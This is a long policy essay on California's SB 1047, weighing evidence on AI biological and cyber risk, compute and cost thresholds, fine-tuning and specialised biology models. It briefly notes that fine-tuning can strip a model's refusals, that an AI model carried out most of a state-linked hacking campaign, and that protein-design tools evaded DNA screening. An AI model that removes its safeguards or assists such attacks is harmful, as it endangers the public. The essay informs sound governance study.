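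*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Christopher Mouton and colleagues at the think tank RAND, describes an experiment in which small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack. They had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts scored how workable each plan was. The study found no statistically significant difference in scores between the teams with a model and those without.

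OpenAI tested 100 people in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists were given a version of GPT-4 that would answer questions the public version refused. Participants worked through tasks covering the stages from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Each average came from only 25 people, so these differences could have been due to chance.

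These were the most relevant experiments available, and opponents had good reason to use them. But neither study appears by name in the Senate Judiciary analysis, Lofgren's letter to Wiener, the letter by Lofgren and Eshoo, the industry groups' request for a veto, or Gandhi's reply. Lofgren instead relied on a review of other people's research, and NetChoice relied on a news item.

The studies would have supported the narrow claim that the models of 2023 gave would-be attackers little or no measurable help with planning, but they could not show that the help was zero. An experiment with 25 people in each group can easily miss a modest effect, and OpenAI's averages all favoured GPT-4. The studies also measured only plans and written answers. Someone with a good plan could still fail in the laboratory, so even a large effect would not have shown that GPT-4 could enable an attack.

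### What one model's result says about the next

SB 1047 was mostly about models that did not exist yet. A null result on GPT-4 is weak evidence about them, and the paper that Lofgren and Eshoo cited helps to explain why. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish the whole task about 11 percent of the time. If a later model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will finish about 60 percent of the time. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore produce a large jump in success on the whole task. Making a weapon resembles the whole task, because completing only some of the steps does not produce a weapon.

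METR has since measured something like this in software work. It estimates how long a task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls to half. Understanding AI reports these figures:

| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
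| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is 180 times the one for GPT-4, less than three years earlier. An increase in programming ability does not prove an equal increase in biology. Still, a conclusion in 2023 that models could not handle long tasks would have been wrong about the next generation.

The uncertainty also limits what supporters could claim. Wiener said that without testing it was "impossible to rule out the chance" of hazardous capabilities in the next generation. That is true of nearly any untested technology. His point justifies testing, particularly at the prices Painter gave, but it does not establish how likely the tests are to find anything.

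On September 12, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, together with a safety report. OpenAI rated the model's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium". It had rated GPT-4o "low" in August. According to the report, o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not enable non-experts to make one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill. OpenAI kept the rating for cybersecurity at "low".

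Bengio told the Financial Times that the new rating made legislation such as SB 1047 more urgent. OpenAI's report supports Wiener's claim of "warning signs" better than anything in the spring analyses, because OpenAI opposed the bill and the report showed a change from one model to the next within weeks. It also supports part of the opponents' case. By OpenAI's own account, the added danger was small because o1-preview could help only people who were already experts. The "medium" rating came from OpenAI's internal policy and was below the level at which the company would have withheld a model from release.

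### The $500 million figure

The $500 million in SB 1047's definition of critical harm was a legal threshold that separated the harms the bill covered from lesser ones, as a felony theft law does with the value of stolen goods. It was not a prediction that AI would cause that much damage, and Wiener published no calculation for the figure.

Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said at the June hearing that nobody had objected to her directly about the definition of critical harm, including the $500 million. But in a letter to the Senate committee that spring, the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, had called the amount "remarkably high" and "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". It asked Wiener to drop the figure for cyberattacks and for crimes committed by a model acting autonomously. Wiener kept it, but by June mass casualties had been added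 as an alternative to the dollar amount in both cases, and damage from several related cyberattacks could be counted together.

The institute was right that it is difficult to estimate damage from test results. A test can show whether a model finds a weakness in a copy of a power company's network. The cost of a real attack would depend on which company the attacker chose, how quickly its engineers noticed and how long the power stayed off, none of which is a property of the model. Although a developer could reasonably test for the ability to break in and treat success as a warning, it could not honestly report that a model was capable of causing $400 million in damage but not $500 million.

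Cyberattacks can cause damage above the bill's threshold. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that the United States attributed to the Russian military, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage without help from a language model. This example does not show how many more such attacks AI would cause, which an estimate of marginal risk requires.

Neither side estimated the probability of a critical harm or the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the damage. The Senate analysis, Lofgren's two letters, the industry groups' letter and Gandhi's reply contain neither figure. Anthropic (2024) came closer than any other major developer to weighing the bill's benefits against its costs. It told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain and gave no calculation.

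Even a rough calculation would have made the disagreement clearer. Suppose developers trained four covered models a year and spent $5 million testing each, which is within Painter's range. To be worth the $20 million a year, the tests would have to lower the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster by four percentage points, or the chance of another NotPetya by 0.2 points. This leaves out deaths and the cost of audits, delays and lawsuits, but it would have given legislators something to ask witnesses about. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is one in ten thousand should reach a different conclusion about the bill from someone who thinks it is one in ten, and it is unclear from the letters who held which view.

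### What tests found in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on biology changed quickly after the veto. In June 2025, the working group that Newsom had convened reported growing evidence that models contribute to weapons risks from novices, and growing evidence for concerns about loss of control. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the working group's three leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes these findings in arguing for stricter rules.

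Developers' tests also raised concerns about biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic compared people planning how to acquire a biological weapon with and without its model Claude Opus 4. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic then released the model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that it would help someone with basic technical training acquire such a weapon. In July, OpenAI put ChatGPT agent in its "high" category for biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies had reasons to make their models sound powerful, but the safeguards cost them money and annoyed some legitimate users.

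An outside test of knowledge gave similar results. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other groups published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered 44 percent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. The Center for AI Safety was not neutral, since its lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, but anyone can compare the scores.

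The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) noted in July that opponents of regulation still considered the evidence too limited to justify rules. A later experiment gave them some support. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the result has the same limits as the null results of 2024.

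The biology tests therefore support Wiener's prediction that later models would show more worrying capabilities, but they do not establish that a model can enable a novice to build a working weapon. Lofgren's statement that there was little evidence of mass-casualty harm was fair in August 2024 but became less accurate within a year, at least for the planning and knowledge that an attack would require.

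The change is easier to see for cyberattacks, because tests can closely resemble real attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It reported no damage on the scale of a critical harm, but the attacks on real organisations make "entirely theoretical" a poor description of the cyber risk that SB 1047 addressed.

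## Computing power as a measure of danger

SB 1047 needed a rule for choosing which future models developers would have to test. Its main rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Critics called these numbers arbitrary. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asking what would happen if a model of that size was needed to "cure cancer". The bill would have allowed that model once its developer had tested it and dealt with any unreasonable risk. But his question does point to a real gap in the rule, because the number of operations used to train a model does not measure what it can do.

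### Wiener's argument for 10^26

Wiener explained the threshold in a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted in April. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. The average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute.
2. Performance on any single task also tends to rise, but less predictably.
3. The largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations.
4. Tests of those models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities.
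5. Developers should therefore test models that use more than 10^26 operations before releasing them.

The first premise has good support. Researchers have found that a language model's "loss", which is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls steadily as training compute rises. These regularities are known as scaling laws. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a chain from compute to loss, loss to capabilities, and capabilities to risk. None of the links is exact, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The last link depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

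Training compute and scores on standard tests are linked closely enough that one can be estimated from the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, uses a model's scores to estimate its compute when the developer keeps that figure secret. On models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is usually accurate enough to tell a model trained with 10^25 operations from one trained with 10^26. The error is larger for some models, such as DeepSeek-V2, which scored as well as a typical model trained with nearly five times as much compute.

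However, an average score can hide how much a model has improved in a particular subject. If a model's average score on fifty exams rises from 60 to 70 percent, its chemistry score might have risen by two points or by forty. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least for a while, and that other abilities seem to appear suddenly. Senate staff also quoted a think-tank report on how hard it is to predict what new systems will be able to do on specific tasks.

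Wiener's case for testing depends mostly on this unpredictability. If developers could tell from compute exactly when a model could help build a weapon, they would have little need to test for it. But for the same reason, nobody could claim that danger begins at 10^26. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that the existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She also pointed out that no deployed model yet met the threshold, so the rule rested on a belief about future models.

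The argument is more convincing if 10^26 marks the limit of what developers had tested. Wiener (2024) later defended the threshold this way in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a reply to two of the bill's opponents, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He wrote that the threshold excluded models "that we know, based on current evidence, lack the ability to cause critical harm". At most, this was true of the models of 2024. The rule would also have excluded every later model below 10^26, including untested models that used compute more efficiently.

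The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in stronger terms than Wiener did. Its staff wrote that SB 1047 assumed advanced models to be "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". A page earlier, they had said that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless.

### Biden's order and the European threshold

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told companies to notify the federal government when they planned to train a model above that threshold, and to report how they protected its weights and what their safety tests found. Wiener told the June hearing that he had modelled parts of the bill on the order "and then promptly got criticized for doing that", according to CalMatters. Using the same number meant developers didn't have to work with two definitions, but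 it added no evidence that 10^26 was the right threshold.

The order also attached lighter duties to the threshold, mainly reporting, while SB 1047 attached audits, safeguards and possible penalties. Heim and Koessler argue that duties should be less costly and less final when they depend on a cruder measure. By that standard, a threshold adequate for the order was not necessarily adequate for the bill.

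The European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Heim and Koessler, the thresholds differ because the American order was aimed at models beyond the existing frontier, while the European law was also meant to cover models already at the frontier. By July 2024, one developer had officially reported a model above 10^25, and outside estimates placed several others above it, including GPT-4.

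In Europe, the developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. SB 1047 had a similar provision, the limited duty exemption, until the Assembly committee removed it in June. An exemption available only after testing would have avoided the problem of certifying a model that did not exist yet, and would have been closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend. They want compute to serve as an "initial filter", with developers free to drop precautions that tests show to be unnecessary. Under the final bill, a developer whose model had passed every test would still have needed an annual audit.

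### How close the largest models were

Assembly staff took the tenfold gap they reported between the threshold and the most advanced models from the Factorial Funds blog. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the gap was smaller. The costs in this table are illustrative estimates based on the rate of $140 million per 10^26 operations worked out below, not what the companies paid.

| Model | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence | Share of threshold | Illustrative cost |
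|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | Low | 21% | $29 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | High | 38% | $53 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0×10^25 | Low | 50% | $70 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 | Low | 64% | $90 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative | 150% | $210 million |
| Grok-3 | 4.6×10^26 | High | 460% | $644 million |

The first three models were public by the end of July 2024. If Epoch AI is right, the threshold was between two and five times the compute they had used, and Wiener's figure of "about 10^25" was also low. The compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, which would close a tenfold gap in 20 months but a twofold gap in six. Legislators who read the staff analysis could easily have thought they had more time than they did.

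Andreessen Horowitz (2024) applied the wrong threshold when counting the models the bill would cover. In a letter to Wiener dated August 2, the firm wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold of 3×10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier, and that the number of covered models would probably triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The three models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B, had all been trained from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26, and none exceeded it. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was below even 3×10^25.

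### Fine-tuning and the 65 million to one comparison

The fine-tuning threshold determined who was responsible for a modified model. Under the June text, the original developer of a covered model stayed responsible for modified copies until someone else fine-tuned one with at least 3×10^25 operations. That person then became the developer of a new covered model. An earlier version set the threshold at 25 percent of the compute used for the original model.

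Assembly staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes. They compared GPT-4's training data, which the Twitter leak put at 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with the amount of data needed to change a model's behaviour. They cited OpenAI's customer guide, according to which behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens, so the original training data was about 65 million times larger.

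The leak is unreliable, but even if GPT-4 had learned from a tenth as many tokens, the ratio would still be 6.5 million to one. A bigger problem is that staff compared tokens, while the bill counted operations. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training operations by 13 trillion tokens gives about 1.6×10^12 operations per token, so one pass through 200,000 tokens would take about 3×10^17 operations. The fine-tuning threshold was around 90 million times higher, so staff were right that the two were very far apart.

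However, changing a model's behaviour does not necessarily give it a new dangerous capability. A company might use 100 examples to make a model answer customers politely or reply in a fixed format, but 100 examples would not teach it a large body of virology that it had never learned.

A small dataset can still be dangerous if it brings out an ability the model already has. A model might know how to carry out a harmful task but refuse to, and a little fine-tuning might stop it refusing. The bill listed the removal of safeguards among the modifications developers had to consider. A developer can prepare for it by removing the refusals first and then running the tests. The March text took this approach by counting a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Preparing for someone who adds new knowledge is much harder, because the developer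 cannot test for an ability the model does not yet have. OpenAI's 100 examples do not show how much data adding new knowledge would take, and Assembly staff acknowledged that the amount of fine-tuning needed to make a safe model unsafe was still unknown.

A more practical objection to the threshold is that fine-tuning would rarely have reached it. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. The highest share they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, those shares are 10^24 and 1.4×10^25, both well below the threshold of 3×10^25. The original developers would therefore have stayed responsible for nearly every modified copy, which gave open-source developers more reason to worry than the 65 million to one ratio did.

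### Would the bill soon have covered start-ups?

Andreessen Horowitz's letter said it was "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups, a claim that can be tested with some arithmetic.

The H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Training runs reach only part of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need nearly five months.

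At a rental price of $2 an hour, that run costs $140 million, and the bill covers the model. The bill stops covering it when the price falls below about $1.43; at $1.40, for example, the run costs $98 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost only $70 million, using a price of $1.80 an hour and what they called "rather optimistic" assumptions. Their figure implies about 39 million chip-hours, which would require chips to run at more than 70 percent of their top speed. If they were right, a model would have needed about 1.4×10^26 operations before the bill applied, even in 2024.

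Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If rental prices followed that trend, the $140 million run of mid-2024 would cost $100 million a year later and $37 million by mid-2028. A start-up that could afford 10^26 operations only because the price had fallen that far would not be covered. Because the bill's cost threshold is fixed, cheaper chips reduce the number of start-ups it reaches. The letter had cited Moore's Law as a reason to expect that number to grow.

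In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, concluded that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". Midha cited better algorithms as well as cheaper computing, and predicted that models using far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match the abilities of a 10^26 model. That forecast was reasonable, but the threshold would not have covered a model that used fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it was.

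Midha's conclusion would have made more sense in March, when the bill still had a "similar performance" clause. Senate staff complained that the clause did not say who would choose the tests for comparing performance, and Wiener had dropped it by June.

The letter's other evidence was that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, and that training costs "routinely exceed" that amount even at early-stage companies. But money raised from investors also pays for salaries, offices and several models, whereas the bill counted only the computing power for one model. At the June hearing, a witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company said his model would not be covered, but that he could imagine spending $100 million on training over the life of the company. That spending would not have triggered the bill either if it were spread across many models.

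Epoch AI reports that Dario Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Anthropic was then one of the world's leading developers. If one of its best models cost well under $100 million, it is hard to believe that early-stage start-ups were routinely spending more.

Opponents were right about some smaller points. Midha asked whether the cost of a model included earlier training runs, human feedback or staff salaries. The wording excluded salaries, because it priced only computing power, but left unclear whether earlier runs counted. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. At $2 an hour, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million, but that figure would have fallen every year. Wiener added a $10 million minimum in August.

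SB 1047 would have covered some start-ups. Grok-3, the first model to pass 10^26 operations by a clear margin, came from xAI, a company founded in 2023, and its training would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the rates used here. The number of such companies was likely to grow, since spending on the largest models was rising much faster than the price of computing was falling. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models past 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, counting by compute alone. If prices keep falling at the same rate, a run of that size will cost about $32 million by then, so the bill's $100 million minimum would have excluded many of the 81.

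Andreessen Horowitz also compared the bill to export rules from the 1990s, which restricted computers slower than today's phones. The comparison is a fair warning about fixed numbers in fast-moving fields, but those rules limited a machine's speed, while the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is a total for a whole training run. ABC News made the same mistake when it described the threshold as operations "per second". At the speed given in Andreessen Horowitz's letter, an iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

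### Research that hardly anyone cited

In his April statement, Wiener gave no source for his claims about compute and performance. In his July letter, he defended the threshold by pointing to Biden's order and to safety tests, again without citing research. Assembly staff cited no research on thresholds either. Andreessen Horowitz did use Epoch AI's data to show how fast training compute was growing, but compared it with the wrong threshold.

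Better evidence was available in two papers. Heim and Koessler first released theirs in May 2024, a month before the Assembly hearing, and Hooker's followed on July 8. Neither paper appears in the Assembly analysis, Wiener's July letter or the section on thresholds in Andreessen Horowitz's letter, though Hooker's would have supported the firm's argument better than its own count of models did. ABC News quoted Hooker in September, after the Legislature had voted.

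The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Heim and Koessler revised their paper to answer Hooker's, which they said "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a poor measure of risk and may become a worse one. They defend using it because a developer can easily calculate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Tests of a model's abilities are much more informative, but they can't be run until the model exists. SB 1047 required cybersecurity and a shutdown procedure before training began, so it needed a measure that was available by then.

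This is a good answer to the charge that the threshold was arbitrary, and some of the bill's supporters gave a version of it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told ABC News that compute was "sort of the best thing we have", though he accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted. It is a weaker answer to Hooker, because the best available measure can still be a bad one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. The threshold's continued usefulness therefore depended on whether that pattern held.

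### Reasoning at run time and cheaper training

CalChamber told the Senate committee in the spring that the thresholds would "become obsolete within a year". In one sense the opposite happened, because the 10^26 threshold applied to no public model in 2024 and began to matter in 2025. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a likely range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. Epoch AI gives no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o1 and o3.

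Those two are reasoning models, and they do their reasoning each time someone uses them, so that computation does not count towards training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes duties based on computation at run time. Reasoning models also go through extra training after the main run, and Heim and Koessler had advised regulators not to count such later stages because they were small.

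Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates took 3.8×10^25 operations to train. If o1 used a similar amount, it had less than twice GPT-4's training compute, yet METR found it could handle software tasks ten times as long. OpenAI had also rated o1's preview version "medium" for weapons risk. SB 1047 might well not have covered o1. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and thought improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Their view looked too confident when o1-preview was released within months.

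Compute still has some use as a measure, though. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter safeguards, is one of the two models that Epoch AI places above the threshold. Epoch AI still considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because it is linked to test scores. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping thresholds to decide which models deserve a closer look at the training stage, and adding separate rules for what happens after training.

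Methods that reduce the compute needed to build a model also make compute a weaker proxy for danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several, including more efficient algorithms and distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation passes on much of the stronger model's ability for far less compute. One of the main arguments against the bill was that models below the threshold could be as dangerous as those above it.

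A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold. Assembly staff had this in mind when they wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm. But the bill would have let the state agency change only the compute threshold, not the $100 million minimum. By January 2027, on the price trend described above, $100 million would buy about 1.6×10^26 operations. Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would then have added no models, because every model between the two would have cost less than $100 million to train. The agency could therefore have narrowed the law but not broadened it. Heim and Koessler had expected regulators to need to do both, lowering a threshold as algorithms improve and raising it if evidence shows that models are harmless.

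Researchers still disagree about what should replace or supplement the 10^26 threshold, although SB 53, California's 2025 law, kept it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. A developer could not then avoid the law by using less compute to train a model and more to run it. LawAI, a legal research institute, prefers combining compute thresholds with other measures, provided regulators can update the thresholds quickly and easily. SB 1047's cost threshold was fixed, so it would not have met that condition. It protected small companies from the bill's costs, but it tied the law to the price of computing, which has no direct connection to how dangerous a model is.

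## Whether smaller models could be as dangerous

SB 1047's fixed minimum of $100 million in training costs leaves out every cheaper model, regardless of what it can do. Opponents argued that if smaller models are also dangerous, a law for the largest ones misses much of the danger. "Smaller" means below the bill's threshold, including both general-purpose models trained with less computing power and specialised models built for a single field. There was more evidence for this argument than most of the people who used it mentioned, but it is a poor reason for a veto.

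### How the claim reached the veto message

The CalChamber coalition wrote in its spring letter that "smaller and/or less performant models can present much greater risks" than larger ones, and that the bill ignored "small but malicious models". It gave no example of such a model. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the letter in their analysis for the April 2 hearing. They agreed with another complaint in the same passage, that the definition of a covered model was unclear, but did not respond to the claim about danger.

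The "similar performance" clause in the March text partly addressed the complaint about smaller models, but the coalition also objected to the clause as too vague. Wiener dropped it in June, which removed the vagueness but made the complaint about smaller models more accurate.

On May 8 the coalition repeated the passage word for word in a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, still without an example. The letter was posted by SIIA (2024), a software trade association that had signed it. In June, Assembly committee staff, who favoured the bill, conceded part of the point, reasoning that better training data and designs might one day make even a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous.

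Two other documents that summer made different objections based on the falling price of computing. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* objected that a company whose model crossed the threshold would stay regulated "in perpetuity" while costs fell for its competitors. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, written by a supporter of the bill, objected to the new cost minimum because it would exempt stronger models every year.

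By August the coalition had changed its wording. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) warned Assembly members about harms from "less costly and more efficient" models. This was an improvement, because an efficient model could plausibly be as dangerous as a wasteful one, but it is hard to see why a less capable model would generally be more dangerous. The coalition repeated the sentence on September 6 in a letter asking Newsom for a veto (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024), and also wrote that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent".

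The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both the September letter and the August letter in which NetChoice and others called the harms "entirely theoretical". Someone who believes that all such harms are remote has little reason to complain that smaller models would go "unchecked", even though they can consistently believe that smaller models are as likely as large ones to cause those harms. Andreessen Horowitz, meanwhile, complained that the bill would reach too many start-ups.

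Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted. He cited nothing to support this. The coalition's two earlier versions of the claim do not include the word "specialized".

These sentences combine three claims that need different evidence and would call for different laws. The first is that specialised scientific models can be dangerous. The second is that developers can train or shrink a general-purpose model so that it matches a much larger one. The third is that a weak model can do more harm than a strong one if someone uses it in the wrong place.

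### The toxic-molecule study

In the SB 1047 hearings, Wiener himself raised the best-known example of a dangerous specialised model. On April 23 he told the Senate Governmental Organization Committee that in 2022 an AI model had generated "tens of thousands of novel toxins" as dangerous as the worst nerve agents, according to CalMatters. He gave this as a reason to "evaluate and mitigate the bad".

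Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the study came about. In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, was invited to tell an international conference on chemical and biological weapons how people could misuse software like its own. To test this, the company's scientists had their program propose toxic molecules instead of medicines. It generated 40,000 in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. The scientists published a commentary on the work in 2022 and briefed the White House.

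The 40,000 molecules were a computer program's suggestions. Nobody made or tested any of them, and the scientists chose not to narrow the list further. Some were known chemical weapons, so not all were "novel", and the toxicity of the new ones was only the program's prediction. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has often failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins thought such software could still speed up the making of a weapon. The study showed that a cheap program can suggest dangerous molecules very quickly. It did not measure marginal risk, meaning how much closer those suggestions would bring anyone to a weapon.

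SB 1047 would not have covered this program. Even if the Mac performed a trillion operations per second, six hours of work would come to about 2×10^16 operations, roughly one five-billionth of the bill's threshold. The bill counted operations used to train a model, not to run it, but nobody spends $100 million training software of this kind. The "similar performance" clause, still in the bill in April, would not have covered the program either, because it compared models on tests of general performance, and those tests cannot be run on a program that only proposes molecules.

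Wiener could reply, with some justification, that he was illustrating what AI in general might do. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, published a few weeks after the hearing, Andres Bran and colleagues connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry programs and had it plan and carry out ordinary laboratory tasks. A person who could not use specialised software alone might manage if a general-purpose model operated it, and the bill would have required testing the largest such models. But Wiener did not make that argument to the committee.

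As he told it, the example was better evidence for his opponents, because it involved a real, small, specialised program that no version of the bill would have covered. Neither the coalition's letters nor Newsom's message mentions it.

The company's scientists suggested screening people before giving them access to such tools, and offering the tools through an online service that could limit what users asked for. These measures are much lighter than SB 1047's annual audits and shutdown plans, and they suit software that a small company can build. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought even these could be premature until someone had shown that the software made weapons easier to develop.

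### Models that design proteins and genomes

Biologists now have much more powerful specialised tools than the one in the 2022 study. Some learn from protein or DNA sequences in roughly the way a language model learns from text, and can then propose new sequences. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink explained how the risk from these tools differs from that of chatbots. A chatbot might let more people attempt an attack, while a design tool is most useful to someone already skilled and might increase the harm that person could do. The paper was available a year before the veto and could have supported Newsom's use of the word "specialized".

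Training the largest of these models took far less computing power than the bill's threshold. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 1.1×10^24 operations to train. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, took about 2×10^24. At the rate used earlier, $140 million per 10^26 operations, the two training runs would have cost about $1.5 million and $2.8 million.

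Laboratory results since the veto make the concern more concrete. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the team had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. A group led by James Black later found that further training could restore some of the ability that leaving out such data is meant to remove.

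In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in Science that freely available protein-design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often missed them. Before publishing, the researchers warned the suppliers and helped fix the software, which then caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. They did not make the proteins, so they do not know how many would have been harmful.

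None of these experiments came close to causing a critical harm, and all the researchers were experts with good laboratories. But the results do support Newsom's claim that smaller models "may emerge" as equally dangerous. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 biological AI tools and put 13 in the group that most needed attention. Most of those 13 were fully open for anyone to download.

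Biden's executive order, from which Wiener took the figure of 10^26, also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Wiener left this threshold out of the bill. If he had included it and exempted these models from the $100 million minimum, the bill would have covered both ESM3 and Evo 2, but not the toxic-molecule program.

The cost of testing was a good reason to hesitate, however. A training run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory can afford. Chris Painter had put the cost of testing a large model at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If testing a biology model cost anything like that, a laboratory would have spent more on testing than on training, before paying for an auditor. The executive order could use a low threshold because it mostly required reports. To use one sensibly, SB 1047 would have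 needed a separate and lighter set of duties.

### Cheaper general-purpose models

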